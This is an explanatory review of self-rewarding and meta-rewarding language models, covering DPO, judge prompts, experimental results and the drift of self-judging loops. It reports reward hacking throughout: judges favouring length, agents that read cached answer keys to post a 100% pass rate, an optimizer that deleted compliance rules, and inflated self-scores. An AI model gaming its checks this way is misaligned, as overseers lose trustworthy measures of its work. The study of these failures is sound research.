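# Self-rewarding language models and the coevolution of agents with the criteria that select them

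## What does it mean for agents and their selection criterion to evolve together?

Modern AI systems improve largely by selection. A training run or an automated search produces many candidate answers, or many versions of a program, scores them, and builds the next round from those that score well. The selection criterion is the rule for scoring them. It may be a set of tests, a benchmark, or a second model trained to predict what people prefer. In most systems the criterion stays the same throughout. Self-rewarding language models are among the exceptions. They grade their own answers and then train on the grades, so the criterion changes along with what it selects.

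Two searches for better coding agents show the difference. A coding agent is a language model together with the prompts, tools and code that let it edit software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started from one such agent and let it rewrite its own code. In each of 80 iterations the search picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent went through its own test logs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code, and the search ran the resulting child on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repair tasks in real software repositories. The success rate rose from 20% to 50%, and the tests never changed. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, ran a related search that also bred code reviewers to grade the coders' work, and at intervals replaced the reviewer in charge if a challenger did better on patches with known verdicts.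 Its best coder passed 82.1% of held-out tasks on a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, against 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluators. (The two searches used different language models, so only the figures within each are comparable.)

Coevolution is the biologists' word for mutual adaptation, and a survey by Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, gives it a formal sense for AI. Write Sᵗ for the whole system at step t, τᵗ for the record of what it has done so far, and Ω for the mechanism that updates it, so that Sᵗ⁺¹ = Ω(Sᵗ, τᵗ). The system coevolves if it contains two different parts, x and y, such that

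xᵗ⁺¹ ≠ xᵗ, yᵗ⁺¹ ≠ yᵗ, and x and y each put evolutionary pressure on the other.

The definition applies only where the agents' output affects what the next criterion will reward. It excludes two chatbots that exchange messages without either of them changing. It also excludes a company that swaps in a newer judge every year, because the agents have no part in the change. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't fit either, because its tests affect which agents are selected but the agents don't change the tests. The self-rewarding model is an awkward case, because one set of weights both answers and grades. But the grades determine what the model trains on, and the training changes the grader, so the definition fits if answering and grading are treated as separate roles, even though one network does both.

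### Rewards, judges and preference pairs

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y, so it can be treated as a policy, written π(y|x). Reinforcement learning gives each answer a number, called the reward, and adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. In evolutionary work, the corresponding number is called fitness, and it determines which variants have offspring.

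For most writing no formula can compute the reward, so people compare two answers and mark the better one, which gives a preference pair with a winner y_w and a loser y_l. A reward model is trained on such pairs to predict how good an answer is. The usual assumption, due to Bradley and Terry, is that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An LLM judge is a language model that does a similar job when prompted to score or compare answers.

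The standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model, freezes it, and trains the policy to earn reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty, a KL divergence with weight β, keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Under the penalised objective, the best policy is the reference policy with each answer reweighted by exp(r/β). Solving that for r gives the reward as β log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss:

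−log σ( β [ log π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

Each logarithm measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of that answer since the start. The loss falls as the winner's logarithm increases relative to the loser's. At first both logarithms are zero, so the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training then doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, with β = 0.1, the loss drops to about 0.626. Pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly change the weights most.

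The formula is the same whether a person, another model, or the model in training marked the winner. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) has the model in training do it.

DPO changes a model's weights by gradient descent, while the Darwin Gödel Machine uses evolutionary search, which leaves the weights frozen and changes code, prompts or rubrics. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its variants in an archive and favours parents that score well and have few children so far, but every agent in the archive retains some chance of selection. This helped, because the line leading to the best agent passed through two dips in performance. An archive also stores agents and scores separately, so a search can discard the old scores and grade the same agents again. A criterion's influence is harder to undo in trained weights, which don't record which criterion produced which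 change.

The selection criterion can change in several ways. The judge, which is the model or agent that reads the work and returns a verdict, may change. The reward function may also change, meaning the formula or program that turns an outcome into a number, such as the credit a simulated robot earns for each metre walked. Someone can rewrite the metric or rubric that a judge applies without changing the judge. New tasks also alter which agents survive, even when the correct answers are beyond dispute.

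### Why let the criterion change

Yuan and colleagues argue from the limits of human labels. A reward model that learns from human preferences may go no higher than human performance, and once frozen it cannot improve while the policy does. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put a number on a related limit. Suppose training has M human comparisons to learn from and may move the policy a distance K (in KL divergence) from its starting point. In their model the average gain in true quality is at most

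s √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where s is the spread in quality among possible answers and p the share of them that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain point, then, only more labels help, and they help very slowly. Doubling the attainable gain means raising M to roughly its fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for the human labellers and supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

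The theorem assumes that the starting policy contains no information about quality. All such information then comes from the comparisons, so retraining a judge on its own verdicts could not raise the limit. A real language model, however, is pretrained on a large amount of text before anyone labels its answers. Self-rewarding relies on the model having learned more about good answers from that text than the labels have drawn out. If it did, the gain would be real but finite. Yuan and colleagues expected the effect to saturate.

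Fixed benchmarks also become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer separate them reliably. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap. The standard error deliberately discounts the size of the test. If the first model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on 500 questions, the index is about 0.92 out of 1. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more. Those with larger test sets were less saturated. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, though only four of the 60 were private. When a search uses a criterion that cannot distinguish between agents, it chooses among them essentially at random. Saturation can also be a good sign, since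 a valid benchmark that every model passes may describe a solved task.

Iacob and colleagues give writing scientific papers and writing proofs as examples of tasks with no benchmark. A new paper has no answer key, but there are records of which papers reviewers accepted, and human grades for Olympiad solutions. One can therefore test a reviewer or a grader against these data, then use it to score the writer.

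These arguments support different changes. If a benchmark is saturated, harder tasks can replace it without any change to the judge. If no benchmark exists, a learned evaluator is needed, but it could stay frozen once trained. Only the argument from human limits includes the explicit claim that the evaluator should keep improving alongside the agent. A search with a fixed criterion can still produce improvements that carry over to other tasks. The best agent that Zhang and colleagues evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. A better reason to replace a frozen evaluator is that agents find its mistakes.

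### Goodhart's law and the danger of drift

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the modern wording dates from 1996 and the idea from work by Campbell and Goodhart around 1970. Suppose a judge scores an answer at its true quality plus one point for every hundred words, because longer answers were usually better in its training data.

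| Length of answer | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 6 | 7 |
| 200 words | 7 | 9 |
| 400 words | 6 | 10 |
| 800 words | 3 | 11 |

A weak optimizer that tries only the first two answers picks the second, which raises both the score and the true quality. A stronger optimizer reaches the fourth answer, which scores higher still but has the lowest true quality of all. This is reward hacking, which means scoring higher on the criterion without getting better at what it was meant to measure. It doesn't require any intent to cheat. Language models trained against reward models show the same pattern. Their true quality at first rises roughly as the square root of the distance from the starting policy, then stalls or falls.

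Hacking can take cruder forms than padding. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running automated loops that rewrote prompts to score higher with an LLM judge. In one failure, the agents read cached answer keys from their environment, so their pass rate was 100% even though their true capability was 68%.

Whether retraining corrects a judge's preference for long answers depends on who labels the new data. If people compare the 800-word answer with the 200-word one, they mark the short one better, and the next judge learns that length is not quality. If the old judge does the labelling, it marks the long one better, which strengthens the next judge's preference for length and leads the next agents to write longer still. The basic objection to a criterion that agents help to shape is that it may drift towards whatever they already do. Wang, Tian and colleagues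 (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe policies and evaluators that adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots. Adding more model judges does not by itself solve the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns of "meta-evaluation drift", in which model judges grow consistent with one another while moving away from human judgment.

Models seem to judge their own work unfairly. In a comparison of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the effect. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about eight percent, so hiding names offers little protection. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that some apparent favouritism elsewhere may be incompetence, because a model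 that gets a hard question wrong is also less able to notice that its answer is wrong. To separate the two, the paper tests whether a judge favours its own wrong answer more than an equally wrong one from a model of similar ability. The distinction matters less in a training loop, because either fault feeds wrong labels into the next round.

### Anchors

In the example, the good retraining differs from the bad in having a source of labels outside the loop. An anchor is a set of human labels, tests or proofs that the loop cannot change and that is used to check the criterion. For a code reviewer, the anchor could be a few hundred patches that human maintainers accepted or rejected. A new reviewer replaces the old one only if it predicts those decisions better, no matter how much the coding agents would gain from its leniency.

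An anchor's influence depends on when it is used. Human labels used only in the first round of training lose influence as the model adds more of its own. A test that every new evaluator must pass keeps its influence for as long as the loop runs. If researchers apply a test only after the run, they can detect drift but it is too late to prevent it.

Even a strict anchor covers only the kind of material it contains. Decisions on papers by human authors are weak evidence of how a reviewer will treat papers by machines. An anchor also becomes less reliable with repeated use. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the score on a finite sample is the measure that becomes a target. In the same way, a loop that uses the same few hundred labels at every replacement is selecting for success on those labels. The labels may also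 be wrong. In one of Wahi's loops, a corrupted label contradicted a set of correct compliance rules, and the optimizer deleted the rules.

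## How does a language model reward itself, and what did the first experiment find?

Yuan and colleagues described self-rewarding in January 2024 and tested it on Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They started the training with a few thousand human examples.

### The human examples and the judging prompt

The examples came from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote prompts and answers and ranked the answers. Yuan and colleagues used 3,200 English prompts, each with a top-ranked answer, to teach the base model to follow instructions. The dataset has rankings but no scores or reasons, so to teach the model to judge, they had a model trained only on the 3,200 examples write evaluations, each with a short justification and a score out of five. They kept the evaluations whose scores matched the human ranking, which left 1,775 examples for training and 531 for testing.

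The judging prompt tells the model to add up points. An answer earns

1. one point for being relevant, even if it is incomplete;
2. another for dealing with a substantial part of the question;
3. a third for answering the basics in a useful way;
4. a fourth for being direct, comprehensive and well organised, in the manner of an AI assistant;
5. a fifth for showing expert knowledge and fitting the question exactly, with nothing superfluous.

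The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then gives the total. Yuan and colleagues compared this additive prompt with an existing one that also used a five-point scale but described each grade as a separate category, so the model had to pick the best-fitting description. Before any training on judging examples, the model ranked two answers in the same order as humans 65.1% of the time with the additive prompt and 26.6% of the time with the existing one. With the existing prompt, its scores had a slightly negative correlation with the human ranking (−0.18). Yuan and colleagues suggest that separate points split the judgment into parts the model can handle, which is plausible, though they didn't test it. The weights were the same in both cases, so whether the model was a usable judge depended on instructions that people wrote.

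### One round, step by step

The base model is M0. Supervised training on the instructions and the judging examples turns it into M1, and only then does self-rewarding begin.

Suppose the next prompt is "My sourdough loaves come out flat and dense. What should I change?" M1 writes four answers, sampled with some randomness so that they differ. It grades each answer three times and averages the scores, because they also vary from one sample to the next. The scores below are invented.

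| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: two sentences, advises a longer rise | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 |
| B: a full page, four causes with a test for each | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 |
| C: a history of sourdough with one tip at the end | 1, 2, 2 | 1.67 |
| D: one paragraph, the likeliest cause and how to check it | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |

The answers with the highest and lowest averages form the preference pair, here B over C, and A and D are not used. If all four averages had been equal, the prompt would have yielded no pair. After M1 has done this for thousands of prompts, DPO trains it to make each preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, which gives M2. M2 then writes and grades its own answers, and training on the resulting pairs gives M3. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

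B and D differ by a third of a point, and a baker might well prefer D. But training reinforces B, so even a slight bias towards long answers in the judge decides what the next model imitates. The pair also doesn't record how far apart the scores were, so DPO would have received the same kind of pair if all four averages had fallen between 4.00 and 4.33. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *CREAM* that forcing a choice between similar answers makes the labels unreliable. With models of about 7 billion parameters, the gains from self-rewarding sometimes faded after several rounds, and they suspect that bias in the rewards had accumulated.

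The losing answers were necessary for improvement. Yuan and colleagues also tried adding 11,254 answers with perfect scores to the supervised training data, without any losing answers. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons against the baseline, which was trained only on the 3,200 instructions, and lost 30%.

### What came from outside the loop

The system Yuan and colleagues ran was less closed than the method's name suggests. To save time, they had a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, write the new prompts by imitating samples of the human ones. In a small trial with 30 sets of examples, M1, M2 and M3 could all write new prompts, though M2 and M3 tended to answer them too.

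The researchers used Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, to help decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps they saved a copy of the model and had Claude 2 compare the new copy's answers to 253 validation prompts with the previous copy's. Claude 2 didn't label any training pairs, but its judgments affected which version of each model the researchers kept.

The human rankings mattered more than either. Without the 1,775 judging examples, the model often failed to give a score in the requested format, and the scores it did give were mostly 4. Ties yield no pairs, so the two rounds produced only 541 and 429 pairs. The models trained on these pairs still improved on the baseline but lagged far behind M2 and M3. The rankings anchor the judge only weakly, because they set its starting point but no later round used them to correct it.

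### Better answers, by GPT-4's judgment

GPT-4 did most of the grading. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. M1 won 9.94% of these comparisons, M2 15.38% and M3 20.44%. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta built from the same base model with over a million human annotations, won 13.87%.

Yuan and colleagues also compared their models' answers to 256 prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties. M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of the prompts and lost on 11.7%. M3 then beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. M1 was about level with the baseline, winning on 30.5% and losing on 30.9%. Learning to judge had therefore not made M1's answers worse, and the improvement came entirely from the two rounds of self-rewarding.

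The gains were smaller in mathematics, code and reasoning. On MT-Bench, a test scored out of ten, the average for those subjects rose from 3.83 for M1 to 4.17 for M3, while the average for writing, humanities and the other subjects rose from 8.55 to 9.10. In reasoning alone, M3 scored 4.80, above M1's 4.35 but below the baseline's 5.30. The authors attribute the difference to the Open Assistant prompts, which contain little reasoning. The judging prompt may also contribute, since none of its five criteria covers correctness, so a wrong solution that is clear, complete and well organised can score four points. For mathematics, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead.

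### A slightly better judge

To test the models as judges, Yuan and colleagues compared their scores with the human rankings they had held back.

| Agreement with people | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers in the human order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers scored 5 that people ranked top ("5-best") | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Whole ranking identical ("exact match") | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
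| Spearman rank correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

Of the 16.6-percentage-point rise in pairwise agreement, 13.6 points came from training on the human-ranked judging data, before any self-rewarding. By contrast, about three quarters of the rise in the two rank correlations came during the self-rewarding loop. In the last round, exact match did not change and the 5-best measure fell by about a point. With 531 test examples, an agreement rate near 80% is uncertain by a point or two, so neither round's gain in pairwise agreement (1.7 and then 1.3 points) is strong evidence of improvement on its own. Still, M3 scored higher than M1 on all five measures, so a small real improvement is the most likely explanation.

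The judge's improvement is surprising, because the pairs in the loop contain answers to ordinary prompts and almost nothing that resembles an evaluation. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* attributes it to the model getting better at following instructions, since grading is also an instruction to follow. If so, better judging is a by-product of the training, and nothing in the loop corrects the judge when it is wrong.

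The improved judge also had little chance to affect the answers. M1 graded the first round and M2 the second, while M3's grades were used only to measure how well it judged. The coevolution in this experiment therefore consisted of one change of judge, from M1, which agreed with people on 78.7% of pairs, to M2, which agreed on 80.4%. To test whether this change helped, one could have M1 grade M2's answers, train a model on those grades, and compare it with M3. Yuan and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their results show that the model gained from training on its own grades and that its grading improved a little, but not that the better grading caused any of the later gain.

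A later experiment did include a frozen judge. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026), Zhu, Jiang and colleagues ran the loop on Llama-3.1-8B with safety questions and took GPT-5's verdicts as the truth. The model's verdicts on its own answers initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and the quality of its answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds. The researchers then deliberately flipped some of the correct labels. Answer quality rose by only 0.3 points when this lowered initial agreement to 80.6%, and fell by 13.3 points when it lowered agreement to 72.1%.

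At that lower level, almost all the damage came from the changing judge. The runs with a changing judge and with a frozen one shared the first update. After that, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points when the model kept judging itself, and by 0.1 points when the judge stayed frozen. The feedback between judge and labels could in principle also help when the labels are good, but this control measures only the harm. Zhu and colleagues found that the threshold varies with the model and the task. Their percentages are for verdicts on single answers, so they aren't comparable with the 80% pairwise agreement in the Llama 2 experiment.

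### Longer answers and other warning signs

The average answer on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 characters for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3. Yuan and colleagues noted that this might account for part of the improvement, and it could account for much of it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) found that one version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The gain from M1 to M3 was 10.5 points. A statistical correction for length narrowed GPT-4's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, but the correction did not yet exist when Yuan and colleagues published their results.

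Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the same method on a much smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and reported both figures in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 16.14% | 26.09% | 27.20% | 28.44% |
| Win rate, corrected for length | 23.52% | 26.74% | 24.82% | 24.01% |
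| Average answer length | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

The uncorrected win rate rose in every round. The corrected rate rose about three points in the first round, then lost most of that gain over the next two. On the weaker Mistral-7B, the corrected rate started at 10.65% and ended at 10.74%. The same training with labels from a separate reward model raised it from 10.18% to 15.91%, so the problem was mainly the self-made labels. On a standard test of reward models, where guessing gives 50%, the two Mistral models judged correctly about 50% and 60% of the time.

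Given these results, length probably inflated the Llama 2 figures too. The size of the effect is unclear because the 70-billion-parameter model began with a far better judge, though the researchers measured that judge on a different test.

Self-rewarding lowered some scores on conventional benchmarks. On the harder part of ARC, a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 57.51% for M1 to 53.13% for M3. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it fell from 60.27% to 57.70%. Yuan and colleagues describe performance on these benchmarks as mostly maintained, and point out that ARC measures which of several options the model assigns the highest probability, a task unlike the one they trained it for. That explanation doesn't apply to GSM8K, where self-rewarding reversed most of the gain from the supervised stage and left M3 only slightly above the base model's 56.80%.

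If GPT-4, the evaluator, shares the trained judge's bias toward long or confident answers, the final test rewards the same faults as the training. To check GPT-4's results, the authors compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and decided each comparison by a majority of three votes. As in GPT-4's evaluation, the later models had the larger advantage over the baseline. This is the paper's only human evaluation of the new answers. The sample was small, the authors were judging their own method, and they did not correct for length.

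### Reward hacking and saturation

Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary. They had run three iterations in a single setting, and only two involved self-rewarding because the first was ordinary supervised training. They had not evaluated safety, and they left open whether reward hacking could occur in the loop and under what circumstances.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small models on their own verdicts about mathematics problems while preventing them from reasoning at length. The share of answers the models approved rose from 72% to 94%, but only about 20% were correct. The gap between approval and accuracy was much smaller when the models could reason and were already right most of the time. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* explains the difference by noting that approval can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of answers that are wrong.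 The danger is therefore greatest where a model is often wrong and can't detect its errors, and a model that answers and judges well has less room to exploit its own mistakes. This makes the general claim in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, that "self-rewarding loops hack their own judges" too broad.

Two rounds were also too few to show where the gains would level off. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* and had an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, score the winning and losing answers. The gap between their scores shrank ninefold. As the model improves, its worst answer improves too, and its four or so attempts at a prompt become more alike.

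The effect on DPO follows from its gradient. Each update is the difference between two directions in the space of the model's weights, one that would make the winner more probable and one that would make the loser more probable, multiplied by β and a factor between 0 and 1. If the model represents the two answers almost identically, the directions nearly coincide and their difference is close to zero, so training stalls even if the judge has picked the right winner every time. In the sourdough example, M1 could learn from the preference for B over C because C was a poor answer. A later model might write four versions of B, and it would learn very little even from a perfect ranking of them.

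## Does training the judge as well keep the loop improving?

In the self-rewarding loop the training pairs consist of answers, so the model's judging improves only as a side effect. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to train the judging directly. They argued that if the judge doesn't improve, the model will stop improving or start to exploit the judge's mistakes. In their method one model writes answers as an actor, scores them as a judge, and compares its own judgments as a meta-judge. Over four rounds the answers improved more than under ordinary self-rewarding, but the judge's agreement with people was about the same at the end as at the start.

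### Pairs of judgments

The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The researchers first trained it on the human-ranked judging examples from the Llama 2 experiment. In each round, the model then wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 new prompts and judged every answer eleven times, using the same additive five-point judging prompt as Yuan and colleagues. Each answer's score was the average of its eleven ratings, and answers with high and low scores formed preference pairs as before.

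For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose eleven scores had the highest variance, because the judge is least certain there, and paired up the judgments of that answer. Suppose one judgment gives an answer about why sourdough turns out flat 5 points for covering four causes, and another gives it 2 points because it never says which cause is most likely. The meta-judge reads the question, the answer, the scoring rules and both judgments, reasons about them, and names the more accurate one. It compares all 55 pairs of the eleven judgments, each in both orders, because language models often favour whichever text comes first.

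A judgment that wins in both orders earns a full point against its rival. If the verdict flips with the order, the comparison is a draw and both judgments earn the same fraction of a point. The method then gives each judgment an Elo score, as in chess. It picks the scores ε that make the observed results most probable, assuming that judgment m beats judgment n with probability σ(ε_m − ε_n). This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to judgments instead of answers. The judgments with the highest and lowest Elo scores form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on pairs of answers and pairs of judgments together.

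This takes a lot of computation, since labelling 5,000 prompts requires 385,000 judgments and up to 550,000 comparisons between them. All the labels also come from the same set of weights, so there is no independent check on a bias that the model has in all three roles.

### Length control

Wu and colleagues also changed how the loop picks pairs of answers, to stop the growth in length that had clouded the Llama 2 results. Let S_max and S_min be the highest and lowest average scores among the answers to one prompt, and let ρ be a number between 0 and 1. The rule is:

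- among answers that score at least (1 − ρ)S_max + ρS_min, choose the shortest;
- among answers that score at most (1 − ρ)S_min + ρS_max, reject the longest.

If the scores run from 1 to 5 and ρ is 0.25, the top tier starts at 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4, and the bottom tier ends at 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. The answers below are invented.

| Answer | Average score | Characters | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
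| A | 5.0 | 2,600 | top |
| B | 4.6 | 1,900 | top |
| C | 4.1 | 1,200 | top, shortest |
| D | 3.0 | 1,500 | neither |
| E | 1.8 | 2,200 | bottom, longest |
| F | 1.0 | 700 | bottom |

With ρ = 0, the pair would be A over F, and the winner would be 1,900 characters longer than the loser. With ρ = 0.25, the pair is C over E, and the winner is 1,000 characters shorter than the loser. However, C scored 0.9 points less than A, so the rule discards some of the judge's information about quality.

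The researchers set ρ to 0 in the first round and instead dropped pairs whose winner exceeded 2,500 characters. They raised ρ to 0.32 for the second and third rounds and to 0.4 for the fourth. The average answer on AlpacaEval 2 stayed close to 2,000 characters throughout. The researchers chose these settings themselves for each round, so the control on length came from outside the loop.

### The answers improved more than the judge

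The control run used ordinary self-rewarding, with the same starting model and the same kind of length control. The table shows each model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and how often its scores ranked two human-written answers in the same order as people did.

| | Start | After judging examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, Meta-Rewarding | 22.9% | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
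| Win rate, self-rewarding | 22.9% | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Agreement with people, Meta-Rewarding | 62.8% | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Agreement with people, self-rewarding | 62.8% | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |

The final gap in win rate is about four points. The control used a gentler length rule (ρ = 0.1 in its last round), but that doesn't explain the gap, since the control reached only 35.8% with ρ = 0.3. The evidence from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult questions, is weaker. Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and the control at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points, and the control had been slightly ahead after the third round.

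So adding pairs of judgments probably improved the answers, an effect Yuan and colleagues could not test. It is less clear that it did so by improving the judge. Each round's model labels the answers for the next round. The first-round model's agreement with people had dropped to 57.7%, yet the second round, which used its labels, brought the largest rise in win rate. The second-round model had the best agreement, 66.6%, but its labels brought a smaller rise than the control achieved in the same round. Perhaps practice at writing careful judgments improves the answers directly.

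Another possibility is that human-written answers are the wrong test. Wu and colleagues suspect that the judge's later decline reflects a shift in its training answers, which come from the model rather than from people. They therefore also had each judge pick the best and worst of seven answers by the starting model, and asked GPT-4 whether it agreed. Training the judge made it improve sooner on this test. After two rounds, GPT-4 agreed with the Meta-Rewarding judge 61.6% of the time and with the control's untrained judge 54.9% of the time. After four rounds the untrained judge had caught up, with 64.4% agreement compared with 64.5%.

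### Generous scores and first places

The meta-judge had its own faults, which grew quickly. When two judgments gave an answer different scores, the meta-judge picked the one with the higher score 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second. It picked the judgment in first position in 43.9% of all comparisons in the first round and 68.1% in the second. When both judgments gave the same score, the rate at which it picked the first one rose from 47.8% to 87.8%.

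A preference for high scores grows with each round of training, because generous judgments win, DPO makes them more probable, and the next judge gives the same work higher scores. The researchers measured this by having successive judges score a fixed set of answers from the starting model. The average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. Reversing the order of two judgments doesn't prevent this, because the order doesn't change which score is higher.

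Inflated scores also leave the judge less room to tell answers apart. The trained judge partly made up for this by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the instructions called for whole points. Even so, Wu and colleagues concluded that the drift towards high scores had sped up saturation, and that position bias had hindered further progress in the third round. The third and fourth rounds trained only the actor, so the experiment includes just two rounds of judge training and gives no evidence that more could have continued to help.

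Using other models as meta-judges might remove some of these faults. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes a system in which several models rate judgments and discard the weak ones, with an 8% improvement over single-model baselines. But it still lists biases shared across models, cost, and sensitivity to prompt wording among the unsolved problems. Using a panel of outside models also loses the main advantage of self-rewarding, which is that the model needs no other judge.

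### Scores can drift without any training

A model's judgments can diverge from people's even if its weights never change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays, starting with 23 by real applicants. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 under a written rubric and suggested improvements, the author rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. Human annotators with a background in the humanities scored the drafts under the same rubric, with three annotators per draft, and none saw two drafts of the same essay.

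With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed and stayed high, while the annotators saw much less improvement and marked the last drafts down. Both sets of scores kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also inflated, but less so, and the annotators' scores rose in the later drafts.

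In one series of rewrites by GPT-3.5, small changes were enough to raise the judge's score. The second rewrite changed some wording in the opening paragraph and added two general sentences about leadership at the end, and the judge raised its score for depth from 7 to 9. The third rewrite was practically the same text, but the judge lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7.

Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each draft in a fresh prompt, without the earlier drafts and comments. Those scores stayed close to the human ones, so the model was capable of a fairer reading. When the author and judge had access to the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the annotators', and more so with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more earlier rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. With so few essays, the study could have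 missed a real gap, but the pattern points to shared context as a cause.

A self-rewarding loop already grades each answer in a fresh prompt, which rules out this route. But its author and judge share weights, so each round of training changes both.

### When the answers become too alike

Temporal Self-Rewarding, by Wang and colleagues, deals with the loop's other problem, the shrinking quality gap between winners and losers. Written out, the gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

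∇L = −β (1 − σ(r̂)) [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

r̂ is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. It is zero at the start of a round, so the factor 1 − σ(r̂) is ½ and the size of the update depends on the difference between the two gradients in the bracket. If both gradients have length 1 and point 60 degrees apart, their difference also has length 1. If they point only 6 degrees apart, its length is about 0.1, so the update is about a tenth as large.

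Wang and colleagues bound the length of the bracket by C‖h_w − h_l‖, where h_w and h_l are the model's internal representations of the two answers and C is a finite number that depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the gradient vanishes. The proof treats answers as points in a continuous space, which text is not, and assumes that C stays bounded as the answers change, so it is better read as explaining a tendency than as guaranteeing collapse. In their experiment, ordinary self-rewarding was still improving in its fourth round, when its length-controlled win rate rose from 17.5% to 19.9%.

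The remedy takes the losers from the past and the winners from the future. Each round has two phases.

1. The current model and the original supervised model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. The winner is the current model's best answer. The loser is the original model's worst answer, unless the current model has written something that scores as low or lower. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
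2. The future model writes seven more answers, and the current model scores them. If the best of these beats the winner from the first phase, it takes the winner's place. The loser stays the same. The researchers then go back to the current model and train it on the improved pairs.

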